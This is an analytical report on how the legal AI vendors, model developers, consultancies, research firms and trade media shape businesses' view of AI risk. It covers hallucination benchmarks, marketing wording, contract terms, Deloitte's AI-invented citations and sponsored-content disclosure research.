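*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, March 2026) is the newest independent test of the two big vendors. It examined the fifty-state survey, a feature that shows how a law differs from state to state. Both vendors advertise it heavily. Thomson Reuters offers to "compare statutes and regulations from all states with one easy search", and LexisNexis says its version turns weeks of research into minutes.

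The researchers asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance and compared the answers with tables that government lawyers spend more than six months compiling. Westlaw's tool got 58% right and Lexis's 64%. Answering yes every time would have scored 50%. Westlaw's tool answered yes too often, with 596 false positives, while Lexis's found only 29% of the provisions it should have found. When the researchers asked Lexis's tool 24 of the questions again, covering three states at a time instead of all fifty, half the answers changed.

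Some of the researchers had helped build a rival tool, STARA, which scored 83%. After finding gaps in the government's tables, the researchers rechecked all 181 cases in which STARA appeared to have wrongly answered yes. It had been right in 135 of them, which raised its score to 92%. They did not have time to do the same for the commercial products, whose true scores may therefore be a little higher than reported. Westlaw's is probably not much higher, because only five of a sample of 47 apparent errors turned out to be correct. The test also covered only one narrow area of law, and Westlaw's 300-character limit on questions forced the team to cut the background they supplied.

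Other results are much more favorable to AI. LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) describes a blind test by the evaluation company Vals AI on 210 research questions. Three specialist products scored between 79% and 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. Lawyers doing the same research by hand scored 71%, although they did better on about a third of the question types. A vendor could fairly tell a law firm worried about AI errors that lawyers make errors too.

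Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis chose not to take part in that test and gave no reason. A third large vendor, vLex, agreed to take part but withdrew before publication, saying the test didn't suit enterprise tools. For buyers, these decisions are a weaker sign of a bad product than the theory of unravelling suggests, because a market leader has little to gain from a comparison with start-ups even if its product is good.

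RAG systems that researchers build themselves also hallucinate. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) combined two search methods with four language models, instead of using commercial products, and asked the systems about European data protection law and a national civil code. Between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one claim that the reference material did not support, depending on the system and the body of law.

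The definition matters here as much as it did for LexisNexis. On data protection law, one system using GPT-5 made an unsupported claim in 36% of its answers, but a claim that the reference contradicted in only 5%. A company could truthfully advertise either figure.

Buyers still have little evidence of how well the current versions of Westlaw and Lexis work. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a survey of studies of such tools, found that the studies appear slowly while the products change quickly, and that no two measure the same task. Court cases provide some further evidence. In April 2026 a federal appeals court criticised a lawyer over a brief that his staff had prepared with CoCounsel. The brief cited real cases but contained false quotations and misleading arguments, and the judges said that the real citations did not excuse him.

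### How the wording changed

The Stanford study made it harder for vendors to claim that RAG had solved hallucination. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* used old web pages saved by the Internet Archive to see what the companies claimed afterward.

In spring 2024 a LexisNexis vice president published a blog post titled "How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations". The post now says "Trustworthy" instead of "Hallucination-Free", and its opening paragraph, which repeated the claim, is gone. The old wording remains in the web address and in the Australian edition. The original post also said, however, that "our promise is not perfection".

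vLex had a passage headed "Safeguarding against hallucination", which it later replaced with advice to "trust but verify". Thomson Reuters moved from avoiding hallucinations to reducing them. UnlikelyAI, a start-up that put "hallucination-free" at the top of its home page in mid-2025, dropped the phrase. CourtAid, a small vendor, claimed in December 2023 to eliminate the potential for hallucination. It hasn't repeated the claim, but the post is still online.

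The reviewer expected to find that every vendor had overclaimed and then backed down, but found a more mixed record. Harvey, one of the earliest legal AI companies, seems never to have promised hallucination-free output, and it published a benchmark of its hallucination rate in October 2024. Legora also appears to have been careful, though few old copies of its pages survive. Thomson Reuters said it avoided hallucinations but, in the same piece, told lawyers to check the sources. Since some competitors did not overclaim, the vendors that did had a choice.

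The order of events fits the idea that public tests discourage bold claims. But other things happened over the same period, including a steady run of court sanctions, and the archive can't show why anyone edited a page. It also holds only written marketing, and LLRX suspects that sales and training staff were more optimistic in person.

Two lawyers in the review said that vendors' assurances had influenced them. The first had been wary of AI because of "horror stories" about invented cases. That lawyer began drafting with a product called Eve after the company gave presentations to the firm and, in training sessions, assured the lawyer that safeguards would minimise hallucinations. The second lawyer cited LexisNexis's blog post in court, claimed to have relied on "its explicit assurance of citation accuracy", and had to pay $3,500 and report the matter to the Bar.

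A lawyer facing a sanction has an obvious reason to blame the software company, and two cases can't show how common this is. Still, the Eve case is interesting because the assurance was modest and included no promise of zero errors. A true statement that a product minimises hallucinations may be enough to reassure someone who was about to check carefully.

### One in 100,000 of what?

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold software that summarised patients' conditions and treatment for medical staff, and at least four large Texas hospitals gave it patient data. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with the company after an investigation found that its figures were probably inaccurate.

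Pieces denied wrongdoing, maintained that it had stated its rate accurately, and paid no fine. It agreed that if it advertised such figures in future, it would explain what they meant and how it had calculated them, or hire an independent auditor to substantiate them. Federal agencies have also pursued companies over AI claims, but this settlement addresses the missing definition unusually directly.

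Buyers can't interpret a rate like this without knowing whether the 100,000 refers to statements or summaries, and the advertisement is consistent with either. A hypothetical hospital that produces 500 summaries a day, each containing 40 statements, should expect one severe error every five days if the rate is per 100,000 statements, but one every 200 days if it is per 100,000 summaries.

The rate also depends on which errors someone judges to be severe, and it leaves out all the others. A summary that gives the wrong date for a scan might not count, even if a doctor wastes an hour because of it.

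The accountancy practice could ask its own vendor the same questions. If the vendor says its assistant is 99% accurate, the partners should ask whether that means 99% of letters or 99% of sentences. If 1% of sentences contain an error and errors fall at random, about a quarter of 30-sentence letters would contain at least one mistake.

### What the contract says

A vendor's contract can show what it will stand behind better than its website does. Thomson Reuters now describes CoCounsel Legal as "Fiduciary-Grade AI" in its *AI legal research comparison for small law firms*. A fiduciary has a legal duty to put another person's interests first, as a lawyer must for a client. On another sales page, *Beyond chatbots*, the company promises "Every output traceable to verifiable sources".

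Thomson Reuters' *Product Specific Terms for Legal Products and Services with AI Functionality* also uses the word, defining "Output" as "any text, information, or other content" that the AI generates in response to a prompt. The sales page describes output as coming with a source, but the contract's definition would also cover an invented case.

Thomson Reuters' *GenAI Terms* also rank the contract documents in case they conflict. The order form comes first, followed by the product's own terms, the *GenAI Terms*, any annexes and schedules, and finally the company's *General Terms and Conditions*. Sales pages are not on the list, so a firm that wants to rely on the claim "every output traceable" should ask for it to be written into the order form.

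OpenAI's terms for individual ChatGPT accounts that took effect in December 2024 were much plainer than most advertising. The company warned that output may not always be accurate and told users not to treat it as their only source of truth. It limited its liability to $100 or the customer's payments over the previous twelve months, whichever was greater. A business that used the service also had to indemnify OpenAI, which meant covering its costs if a third party made a claim arising from that use.

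Suppose someone at the accountancy practice pays $20 a month for such an account and uses it to draft a letter. The letter gives the wrong tax threshold, and the mistake costs a client $15,000. The practice could recover at most $240 from OpenAI. If the client also sued OpenAI, the practice might have to pay OpenAI's legal bill. Companies that buy OpenAI's business plans sign a different agreement.

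A company can reasonably refuse to insure every letter for $20 a month. Ordinary software contracts contain similar limits, and the software would cost much more without them. But the people who read the advertisement often aren't the people who read the contract, and in a twelve-person firm perhaps nobody reads the contract.

### Who does the checking

"Trust but verify" is more honest than "hallucination-free", but it leaves the checking to the customer. Magesh and colleagues write that lawyers must then either check every statement and citation, losing much of the time AI was supposed to save, or rely on a tool without being told its weak spots.

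In an example with invented figures, a firm asks its AI assistant 200 questions a month and 2% of the answers are wrong, which makes 48 errors a year. If staff catch 90% of the errors, they miss about five a year. If reassuring marketing leads them to check less carefully and they catch only 50%, they miss 24.

| Answers that are wrong | Errors a year | Missed if checking catches 90% | Missed if checking catches 50% |
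| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 48 | about 5 | 24 |
| 1% | 24 | 2 or 3 | 12 |
| 0.4% | about 10 | 1 | about 5 |

To make up for the drop in checking, the vendor would have to cut its error rate fivefold, from 2% to 0.4%. A firm that kept checking at 90% while its vendor halved the error rate would get the full benefit of the better product. The checking rates of 90% and 50% are assumptions, and experiments on warnings and trust are needed to show how much people really cut back on checking.

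Carefully checking 200 answers a month at ten minutes each takes more than 33 hours, most of a working week. Thomson Reuters invites small law firms to "Win back the hours you lose to research", and a firm that believes this won't have planned for those 33 hours. Checking may still be quicker than doing the research from scratch. But when a vendor advertises the time saved separately from the need to check, customers have to work out for themselves that checking reduces the saving.

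### How the AI developers write about safety

Many products sold to businesses run on models from a few large developers. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) examined how three of them, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, write about safety on their own websites. They searched each site for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and took the top 25 results from each site, for a total of 75 documents by July 2025. About half were blog-style updates, and most of the rest were opinion pieces.

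They used critical discourse analysis, a method of close reading that looks at how language gives some speakers authority and makes particular arrangements seem natural. Two researchers separately labelled passages in samples of the documents, compared their labels and refined the list. One of them then went through the whole collection.

Researchers found that the AI companies they studied spread responsibility among themselves, their users, governments and civil society, but said little about who would be held responsible for actual harm. Google warned that users might put more faith in a system's correctness "than is warranted", and its usage policy lists what users must not do. Google also advised governments to be cautious about changing liability law, because the wrong rules could place blame unfairly or stifle innovation.

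The documents also treat safety as a process that never ends. OpenAI wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", which supports its policy of releasing systems gradually and learning from what happens. Anthropic compared its testing of models with radiation monitoring at nuclear power stations and flight tests for new aircraft. De and colleagues argue that such comparisons lend the companies legitimacy. Regulators can shut down nuclear plants and airlines, and a reader who knows that may assume that AI developers face the same oversight.

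Much of this material discusses bioweapons and systems that deceive their makers, so it isn't soothing. Any reassurance comes from the suggestion that capable people have the risks under control. OpenAI's announcement of its safety committee, for example, names a retired general among the advisers.

Discourse analysis can't establish whether the companies' claims are true. OpenAI's remark about the limits of lab research is correct but also convenient for OpenAI, and a close reading can't show whether it is candour or an excuse. The researchers didn't ask readers what they made of the documents, and they say their interpretation can't be generalised. They also left out marketing pages, and dropped Microsoft because most of its documents were written for businesses, so their sample excludes the kind of material the partners in the accountancy practice are most likely to read.

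## How consultancies and research firms frame AI risk

Consultancies and research firms that advise large companies usually know much more about AI than their clients do, but they can also earn money at every stage of a client's AI project. That gives them a reason to encourage the project and, once it is running, a reason to worry the client about it.

### Where the money comes from

A consultancy that advises a client to adopt AI can also install it and have a partnership with the vendor whose model the client uses. Some consultancies also sell assurance, meaning they are paid to check a system or a company and vouch for it.

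AI and technology services brought in more than 40% of Boston Consulting Group's $14.4 billion revenue in 2025 (BCG, 2026). AI work alone brought in 25%, or about $3.6 billion (Bloomberg, 2026). Accenture, a much larger firm, earned $74.2 billion in its 2026 financial year, when more than 400 clients began their first advanced AI work with it (Fairfield, 2026). Its generative AI bookings (the value of contracts signed) rose from $300 million in 2023 to $5.9 billion in fiscal 2025 (S&P Global, 2025). Analysts then expected these to reach $9.3 billion in 2026 while Accenture's total bookings grew only about 5%, so generative AI would account for most of the growth.

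The vendors need the consultancies too. In February 2026, OpenAI signed multi-year agreements with McKinsey, BCG, Accenture and Capgemini to install Frontier, its platform for running AI agents, at their clients. TechInformed reports that OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, said the company chose these firms for their deep relationships with the companies it wanted to reach. Millward (2026) reports in *Microsoft Puts $2.5B Into New ‘Frontier’ Division To Accelerate Enterprise AI* that Microsoft named Accenture, Capgemini, EY, KPMG and PwC as partners when it launched a $2.5 billion deployment business in July. BCG has also joined that venture, with "joint investment from both organizations".

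These ties can help clients, because a consultancy needs experience with OpenAI's platform to advise on it well. But a board that asks one of these firms whether to keep its existing software or switch to AI agents is getting advice from a partner of the company that sells the agents. Fortune (2026) expected the alliances to cause tension between the consultancies and the makers of conventional business software.

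### The risk of thinking too small

McKinsey's *Superagency in the workplace*, published in January 2025, tells business leaders that their risk is "not thinking too big, but rather too small" and that they must "advance boldly today to avoid becoming uncompetitive tomorrow". The report takes its theme from a book by Reid Hoffman, who co-founded an AI company and invests in others. It also quotes the heads of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic.

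McKinsey discussed safety and recommended independent tests of AI systems, but it also wrote that "AI is gradually becoming less risky". As evidence, it cited Stanford University's Transparency Index, on which Anthropic had gained 15 points to reach 51 out of 100. The index measures how much developers disclose, and a company can disclose more about a system without making it safer.

The same report found poor returns. Of the American executives McKinsey surveyed, 36% had seen no change in revenue from AI. The text mentions that just 23% had seen costs fall, but only the chart shows that 43% had seen them rise. McKinsey concluded that companies needed bigger ambitions, though a cautious reader might think that waiting had been sensible. It then noted that nearly 70% of corporate transformations fail and introduced its own framework, Rewired, for getting them right.

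In one heading, McKinsey wrote that half of business leaders think their companies release AI tools too slowly. The figure was 47%, while 45% thought the pace was about right and 9% thought it was too fast. McKinsey could equally have written that half of leaders saw no need to speed up.

The message continued in 2026, usually in shorter form. McKinsey's newsletter *Building an agentic organization, the AI transformation manifesto, and more* (2026) told readers that "the race is on" to rethink business software and that consumer goods companies must use AI "or risk ceding ground". In March, EY (2026) contrasted public debate about trust and risk with people's behaviour, which "tells a different story", and praised eight "Pioneer" markets. Its evidence was that only 16% of people across 23 markets had used AI that acts on their behalf in the past six months. In April, BCG wrote more mildly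 that patients' use of AI was "inspiring providers to move faster, build trust". The most dramatic wording came in 2025, when EY warned that "History will remember which leaders stood still".

### When hurry is good advice

The risk-of-inaction frame makes delay look dangerous, so someone who wants to test a product before the company buys it has to justify a step that would normally be considered careful.

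Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI assistant would save the accountancy practice $30,000 a year. If the partners start using it today, there is a 20% chance of a mistake that costs them $100,000. If they first spend three months testing it, they lose $7,500 in savings but cut that chance to 5%. Testing therefore lowers the expected cost of mistakes by $15,000, from $20,000 to $5,000, which is twice the savings lost. A consultant who mentions only the lost $7,500 is giving bad advice, even though the figure is correct.

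But if the assistant will only draft internal notes, and the worst mistake would cost $20,000, testing costs $7,500 and saves only $3,000 on average. In that case, the partners should start at once. With these figures, testing pays only if a mistake would cost more than $50,000. Starting quickly can also be right if competitors are using AI to cut their prices, or if staff need months of practice before they use it well.

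McKinsey's own research suggests that most companies have not fallen far behind by waiting. In a survey of 1,719 people in May and June, eight in ten said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% credited it with any contribution to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier (Tinkoff, Van der Veken et al., 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). This could change quickly, since AI is improving fast.

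Only 6% of the companies in McKinsey's survey were "high performers", which credited AI with at least 5% of profit and called its value significant. McKinsey presents them as a model for other companies because they spend more on AI and are about three times as likely to have redesigned how work gets done. But there were only 92 of them, and they estimated AI's share of profit themselves. Their success may also have led them to spend more, since a company that profits from AI has good reason to buy more of it. The high performers reported working on more of AI's risks than other companies did, so their example doesn't support skipping risk checks.

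Announced plans also exaggerate the race. EY (2026) reported in July that 35% of senior leaders at organisations investing in AI had expected a year earlier to be spending at least $10 million on it by then, but only 23% were. Of the leaders surveyed, 18% had planned to give AI at least half of their total budget, but only 3% had done so. A board that judged its competitors by their plans would think it was further behind than it was.

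Alexander Sukharevsky, who leads McKinsey's AI practice, said in CXOTalk's *McKinsey on Agentic AI* (2026) that out of thousands of corporate transformations, fewer than 100 companies had captured more than two-thirds of the value, and that these winners earned about $3 for every $1 they invested. He argued that companies should therefore do everything on McKinsey's list, because those that miss one element don't get the value. The same figures could also be a reason to start small.

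### Surveys that find a need for the firm's services

A survey gives a consultancy news to publish and a reason to call clients. These surveys are often informative, and McKinsey deserves credit for publishing flat profit figures that don't help sell the product. To judge a survey, it helps to know who answered, what counted as a risk, and what the firm sells to people worried by the results.

McKinsey's survey respondents mostly come from organisations far larger and keener on AI than the average business. Nearly nine in ten said in 2026 that their organisations regularly used AI, compared with 22% of American businesses in the Census figures. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, 36% of the respondents worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion. That is a reasonable sample for McKinsey's clients, but the "nine in ten" figure would mislead a twelve-person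 practice.

Some surveys emphasise losses. EY (2025) reported that 99% of companies had lost money because of AI-related risks, and 64% had lost more than $1 million. The figures come from an anonymous online survey of 975 senior executives in 21 countries, all at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue. The most common risks were breaking AI regulations (57%), harm to sustainability goals (55%) and biased outputs (53%), though many people who saw the headline would have pictured an AI system making expensive mistakes.

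The longer version, EY's *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?*, puts the average loss at $4.4 million, or $4.3 billion across the sample. The average loss is less than 0.5% of annual revenue for companies of this size. EY also found that companies with real-time monitoring of their AI were more likely to report growing revenue and falling costs. EY calls this a correlation in its press release, and well-run companies may be better at both monitoring and financial performance. In the article, EY nevertheless tells leaders to "increase the return on your AI investments" by strengthening governance, and recommends controls, committees and training for executives. EY sells risk consulting and assurance services.

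Nine months later, in the July survey, 98% of senior leaders at American organisations investing in AI reported a positive return. Both results can be true, because a project can cause losses and still pay off overall. But when nearly everybody gives the same answer, a buyer can't learn from the survey why some companies do better than others.

McKinsey's surveys give very different figures for harm. CX Today's *McKinsey’s State Of AI* reports that 51% of respondents to the firm's 2025 survey had experienced at least one negative consequence from AI. In McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), only about 8% of organisations reported an AI incident.

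| Survey | Who answered | What the firm counted | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EY, 2025 | 975 senior executives at companies with revenue above $1 billion | Financial losses from AI-related risks | 99% |
| McKinsey, 2025 | People whose organisations use AI | At least one negative consequence | 51% |
| McKinsey, 2026 | About 500 organisations, through staff who handle AI governance, risk or investment | AI incidents | about 8% |

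The range is so wide mainly because the firms counted different things.

McKinsey, which sells advice on AI, found that organisations spending at least $25 million on responsible AI were far more likely to report large gains from AI, and concluded that such spending is "not a tax on innovation". The comparison partly reflects organisations' size, because few small ones can spend that much on responsible AI.

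Governance advice may still be sound, and EY has some evidence that companies need it. In a March poll of technology companies, EY (2026) found that 85% of leaders put speed to market ahead of exhaustive vetting of AI, and that 45% had confirmed or suspected a leak of sensitive data in the past year. Putting speed first is roughly what years of advice had recommended. EY also presents governance as a way to keep moving fast. George Haggar, who leads its risk consulting in the Americas, said in July that guardrails allow organisations to "safely accelerate".

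### Deloitte's invented references

Consultancies also use AI in their own work. In Australia, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid Deloitte A$440,000 (about US$290,000) for an independent assurance review of an IT system that automates penalties for people on welfare. The department wanted to know whether the system followed its rules. It published the 237-page report in August 2025.

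Chris Rudge, who researches welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that the Deloitte report credited his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford with a book outside her field that he had never heard of. He said he knew at once that it was either a hallucination or "the world's best kept secret". The book and other works in the references did not exist, and the report also included an invented quotation from a judge in *Amato v Commonwealth*, a 2019 case about unlawful automated welfare debts. The Australian Financial Review reported Rudge's findings in late August, according to *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025).

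Deloitte checked the report and confirmed that some references were wrong. The department published a corrected version on Friday 3 October, ahead of a long weekend in much of the country. Only this version disclosed that Deloitte had used Azure OpenAI, a generative AI system, to help produce the report. Deloitte agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee, but Senator Barbara Pocock of the Greens wanted the whole fee refunded (Johnson, 2025, *Deloitte to part repay government over dodgy AI report*). On the Monday after the corrected report appeared, Anthropic announced a partnership to make its Claude models available to more than 470,000 Deloitte staff.

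Deloitte's new version stated that the changes "in no way impact or affect the substantive content, findings and recommendations". This may be right. If its consultants tested the IT system and found faults, those faults exist whatever the footnotes say, and the department said it was still working on the recommendations. But if Deloitte could remove references meant to support its argument without changing any conclusion, they had not supported it, and readers who relied on them had no basis for their confidence. Outsiders also can't tell which findings came from tests and which from an AI's summary of a case.

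Johnson points out that Deloitte advises clients that humans should always review AI's work. Yet the firm missed more than a dozen errors itself, despite its expertise, staff and large fee. An accountancy practice whose vendor tells it to have someone read each letter before it goes out therefore has reason to doubt that this check will be enough.

A similar case came to light in Canada the next month. Newfoundland and Labrador had paid Deloitte nearly $1.6 million for a 526-page health-care plan. The Independent, a local news outlet, found that the plan cited papers that don't exist and used some of them in its cost-effectiveness analyses. Deloitte Canada said it "firmly stands behind" the recommendations and had used AI only to support a few citations (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*).

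Two cases can't show how often consultancies make such errors. Both surfaced because governments published the reports and someone with the right knowledge read them. Reports for private companies usually have no such readers.

### Paid by the companies they rate

Research firms have a different conflict of interest. Gartner, the best known, sells subscriptions to companies that buy technology and to the vendors that make it. Vendors also pay to exhibit at its conferences and to distribute copies of reports that rate them well. Gartner also advertises, and one of its conferences sponsored the CXOTalk interview in which McKinsey's Sukharevsky described his recipe for AI.

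Gartner's most influential product is the Magic Quadrant, a chart that rates the vendors in a market on "ability to execute" and "completeness of vision". Vendors that score high on both are "leaders", and those that score low on both are "niche players". Neither axis measures how often a vendor's AI invents things, so a company that picks a leader still has to find that out.

ZL Technologies, a Californian maker of email archiving software, sued Gartner in 2009 after the firm's analysts repeatedly placed it among the niche players on a chart of vendors. ZL argued that the chart favoured large vendors with big sales and marketing budgets over better products. A federal court dismissed the case, and an appeals court agreed in 2011, because the placement was an opinion that nobody could prove true or false. The case ended before a trial, so it did not settle whether vendors that pay Gartner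 get better ratings. It did leave buyers with little legal protection, because the rule that advertisers need evidence for objective claims about their products does not cover a vendor repeating Gartner's opinion.

In *The Sociology of a Market Analysis Tool* (2009), Neil Pollock and Robin Williams of the University of Edinburgh studied how Gartner makes its Magic Quadrant chart. They found that the chart both describes and shapes the market, because buyers use it to choose between vendors whose reputation and future conduct are hard to judge. They also reported that the chart was highly controversial and that analysts had to answer to both vendors and buyers.

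Gartner's defence is that vendors can't buy a place on the chart or a better position. It keeps its analysts separate from its sales staff and has an ombudsman who hears complaints. It also has a strong commercial reason to be fair, since buyers would stop paying for ratings they thought were for sale. These safeguards probably work better against outright favouritism than against bias from familiarity. Any vendor can brief Gartner's analysts for free, but only paying clients can ask them for advice, including on how to present themselves.

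## How trade media and sponsored content carry the message

The twelve-person accountancy practice probably doesn't pay for Gartner's research. Its partners are more likely to read about AI in a free newsletter for accountants, or hear about it on a podcast or at a breakfast event. Vendors often help pay for all three. The publisher needs the money, and the vendor needs to reach people who trust the publisher more than they trust a salesperson.

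### From the vendor to the reader

Sponsored content looks like editorial work, but an advertiser paid for it or wrote it. A vendor's claim can also reach the partners by other routes, some of which leave even less trace of the vendor.

| Route | Who chooses the words | What readers can usually see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Press release that becomes a news item | The vendor, then a reporter | The vendor's name, but not how much of the text is the vendor's |
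| Private briefing | A reporter who has heard the vendor's account | Named quotations, but not who proposed the story |
| Opinion piece by a vendor's executive | The vendor | A byline and perhaps a job title |
| Sponsored article | The vendor or the publisher's advertising staff | A label such as "sponsored" or "partner content" |
| Event | The speakers, some of whom may work for sponsors | Sponsors' logos, but not always who paid for a speaking slot |
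| Podcast | The host and the guest | The advertisements, but not always the host's other ties to the guest |

In the United States, the FTC requires a clear and prominent disclosure on an advertisement that looks like an article. An "opinion" tag, such as the one TechRadar's business section gave Drofa's *Everyone is now an AI company. But here’s the real challenge* (2026), only marks a piece as one person's view rather than news. Readers still have to find out for themselves what the writer's employer sells.

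On April 2, 2026, OpenAI bought TBPN, a talk show about technology and business that streams live for three hours every weekday. In a message to staff announcing the purchase, which the company published, senior executive Fidji Simo promised that TBPN would keep choosing its guests and making its own editorial decisions (OpenAI, 2026). She also looked forward to using the hosts' "comms and marketing instincts" outside the show. TBPN would report to Chris Lehane, the executive who wanted less alarming talk about AI.

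Trade sites reported OpenAI's promise of editorial independence for TBPN in different ways. Developments Today's *OpenAI acquires TBPN* presents the independence as something "the company says". Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI* states without attribution that TBPN "will continue to operate with editorial independence", though it does mention Lehane. Net Influencer (2026) used the heading "Editorial Independence Preserved" before anyone could know whether OpenAI would keep its promise. The Information reported in a single sentence that the hosts would stay independent and would also advise OpenAI on marketing.

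If nobody paid for these items, none of them needed an advertising label. The promise was about a talk show, but a claim about a product can lose its attribution in the same way. "The company says its assistant made 60% fewer errors in its own tests" can easily be shortened to "assistant makes 60% fewer errors". The partners may then assume that somebody checked, and they may never learn otherwise. Outlets rarely return to a story to see whether an AI product worked as described, according to Marisa Porto, a journalism professor cited in Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*.

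### Whether advertisers influence coverage

Advertisers may also influence which stories a publication leaves out, and readers can't learn about those omissions from a sponsored-content label. The best evidence of advertisers' influence comes from cigarette and car advertising.

Warner, Goldenhar and McLaughlin (1992), in *Cigarette advertising and magazine coverage of the hazards of smoking*, studied 99 American magazines over 25 years between 1959 and 1986. The chance that a magazine would publish an article on the risks of smoking in a given year was 11.9% for magazines without cigarette advertising and 8.3% for magazines with it. After the researchers adjusted for other influences on coverage, the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance.

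For women's magazines, the yearly chances were 11.7% and 5.0%. This difference did remain after the adjustment, but the estimate of its size was very imprecise.

How much a magazine earned from cigarette advertising mattered more clearly than whether it carried any. The average magazine in the sample got 6% of its advertising revenue from cigarettes, and a magazine with that share was 38% less likely (plausible range 18% to 55%) to cover the risks of smoking than one with no cigarette advertising. In women's magazines, each extra percentage point of revenue from cigarettes had three times the effect it had elsewhere.

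This could partly reflect the kind of magazine. An editor who cares about health might both refuse cigarette advertisements and commission articles on lung cancer, and statistical adjustment may not fully account for this. Individual cases, such as the three Okie describes in *Tobacco Ads Snuff Out Anti-smoking Articles*, don't settle the matter either. The *Ladies' Home Journal* cut every reference to smoking from an article it had commissioned on women's health. *The New Republic* commissioned an article about the effect of cigarette advertising on the press, then decided not to print it. *The Atlantic* turned down a similar proposal from one of its main writers. The editors all denied that advertising played any part, and editors drop articles for many reasons.

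Car recalls are a cleaner test of advertisers' influence, because readers want to know more about a dangerous car while its manufacturer would prefer less attention. Beattie and colleagues (2021), in *Advertising Spending and Media Bias*, compared car makers' advertising in American newspapers with the papers' coverage of recalls from 2000 to 2014. Newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by manufacturers that had advertised with them more regularly over the previous two years. Readers' interests don't easily explain that difference.

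Neither study covers AI or trade media. The pressure could be stronger in a magazine for accountants than in a daily newspaper, because software companies may supply much of the magazine's advertising, while the newspaper can also sell space to supermarkets and airlines. But accountants know their field and might notice if their magazine ignored a product that kept getting tax rules wrong. It's unclear which effect is larger, and I wouldn't apply the 38% figure to AI vendors.

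### How many readers notice the label

Sponsored articles come with a disclosure, but most people miss it. *The effects of disclosure format on native advertising recognition and audience perceptions* (Amazeen and Wojdynski, 2018) reports an experiment with 800 American adults. Amazeen and Wojdynski placed a real article about how people use smartphones for banking, paid for by Bank of America, on pages that looked like Vox, *The New York Times* or *The Wall Street Journal*, and varied the label. Only 9% of the people who saw the sponsored versions recognised the article as advertising.

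| Feature of the label | Share who recognised the advertisement |
| --- | --- |
| "Partner content" | 3.4% |
| "Sponsored content" | 9.8% |
| "Paid advertisement from" the sponsor | 12.0% |
| Small grey text | 5.5% |
| Large text on a red background | 11.0% |

Better labels helped, but even the plainest wording left 88% of readers unaware by this measure. The measure may slightly undercount recognition, because the researchers first asked whether there was any advertising on the page, and some people may have thought only of banners. An earlier experiment by Wojdynski, described by the European Journalism Observatory, found a higher recognition rate of 17.5%. Another 14.6% noticed the label but thought the label itself was the advertisement.

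Younger and better-educated people did better in the 2018 study, so the partners in an accountancy practice might do better than average. Nobody in either experiment was buying for a business, and a business buyer might read more carefully.

Publishers have a reason to make the labels on sponsored articles hard to notice. Readers who recognised the Bank of America article as advertising rated the publisher's credibility at 3.93 out of 7, compared with 4.46 among those who didn't. Advertisers also prefer articles that pass for news, and Amazeen and Wojdynski cite evidence that publishers have toned down their labels after advertisers complained they were too easy to recognise.

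People can also recognise an advertisement and still be persuaded by it. In a 2025 experiment described by Boston University, labelling an ExxonMobil advertisement written like a news article more than doubled the chance that people recognised it as an advertisement. But people who saw the label were just as likely as the others to agree that companies like ExxonMobil were investing heavily in becoming greener. Michelle Amazeen, the study's first author, told the University of Cambridge that labels "didn’t help them recognise that the material was biased and misleading". Warning people in general terms about misleading tactics worked better, because it gave them something to look for in the text.

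If AI advertising works similarly, a partner who reads a sponsored article about how fast accountants are adopting AI may discount the source but still remember the claim and worry about falling behind.

### What the news about AI looks like

The most familiar figures on AI news predate ChatGPT by four years. In 2018 researchers examined eight months of reporting by six British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles centred on new industry products, announcements and initiatives, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. The institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reports that a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

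Leading newspapers have since become more guarded. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, found that three prominent American dailies were generally cautious in tone and wrote more about everyday uses and current effects than about speculative futures. The tone was more positive when the only people discussing a tool were its developers or vendors. Outside voices may make articles more sober, but it could also be that short pieces on pleasant new products are less likely to include them.

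João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023, and also found less hype than critics had assumed. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* quotes Magalhães as saying that journalists still served large technology companies by presenting AI as inevitable. A worried article can do this as easily as a cheerful one. A business owner who believes AI is inevitable has little reason to consider anything except when to buy it.

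Trade media are different. The best comparison comes from *Covering AI in Danish business*, for which Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg (2026) read 498 articles published in 2025 about AI in Danish companies. They judged each article's tone from its headline and subheading, and assigned it one main subject.

| | Trade media | National news media |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Presented AI positively | 54% | 38% |
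| Presented AI negatively | 11% | 34% |
| Mainly about strategy and market position | 39% | 23% |
| Mainly about regulation, responsibility or data security | 6% | 18% |

Readers of the national press were therefore about three times as likely to come across an article that presented AI as a problem, and also one about the rules. The researchers had excluded press releases distributed by Denmark's main news agency, so those didn't cause the gap.

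Tone is hard to judge consistently. In a first trial on ten articles, the three researchers all agreed on tone only a quarter of the time, so they cut their scale from five grades to three and agreed more often. All three are journalists, two of them at outlets in the study, and a foundation linked to Danish industry paid for the programme. None of this seems likely to explain a difference as large as 11% versus 34%.

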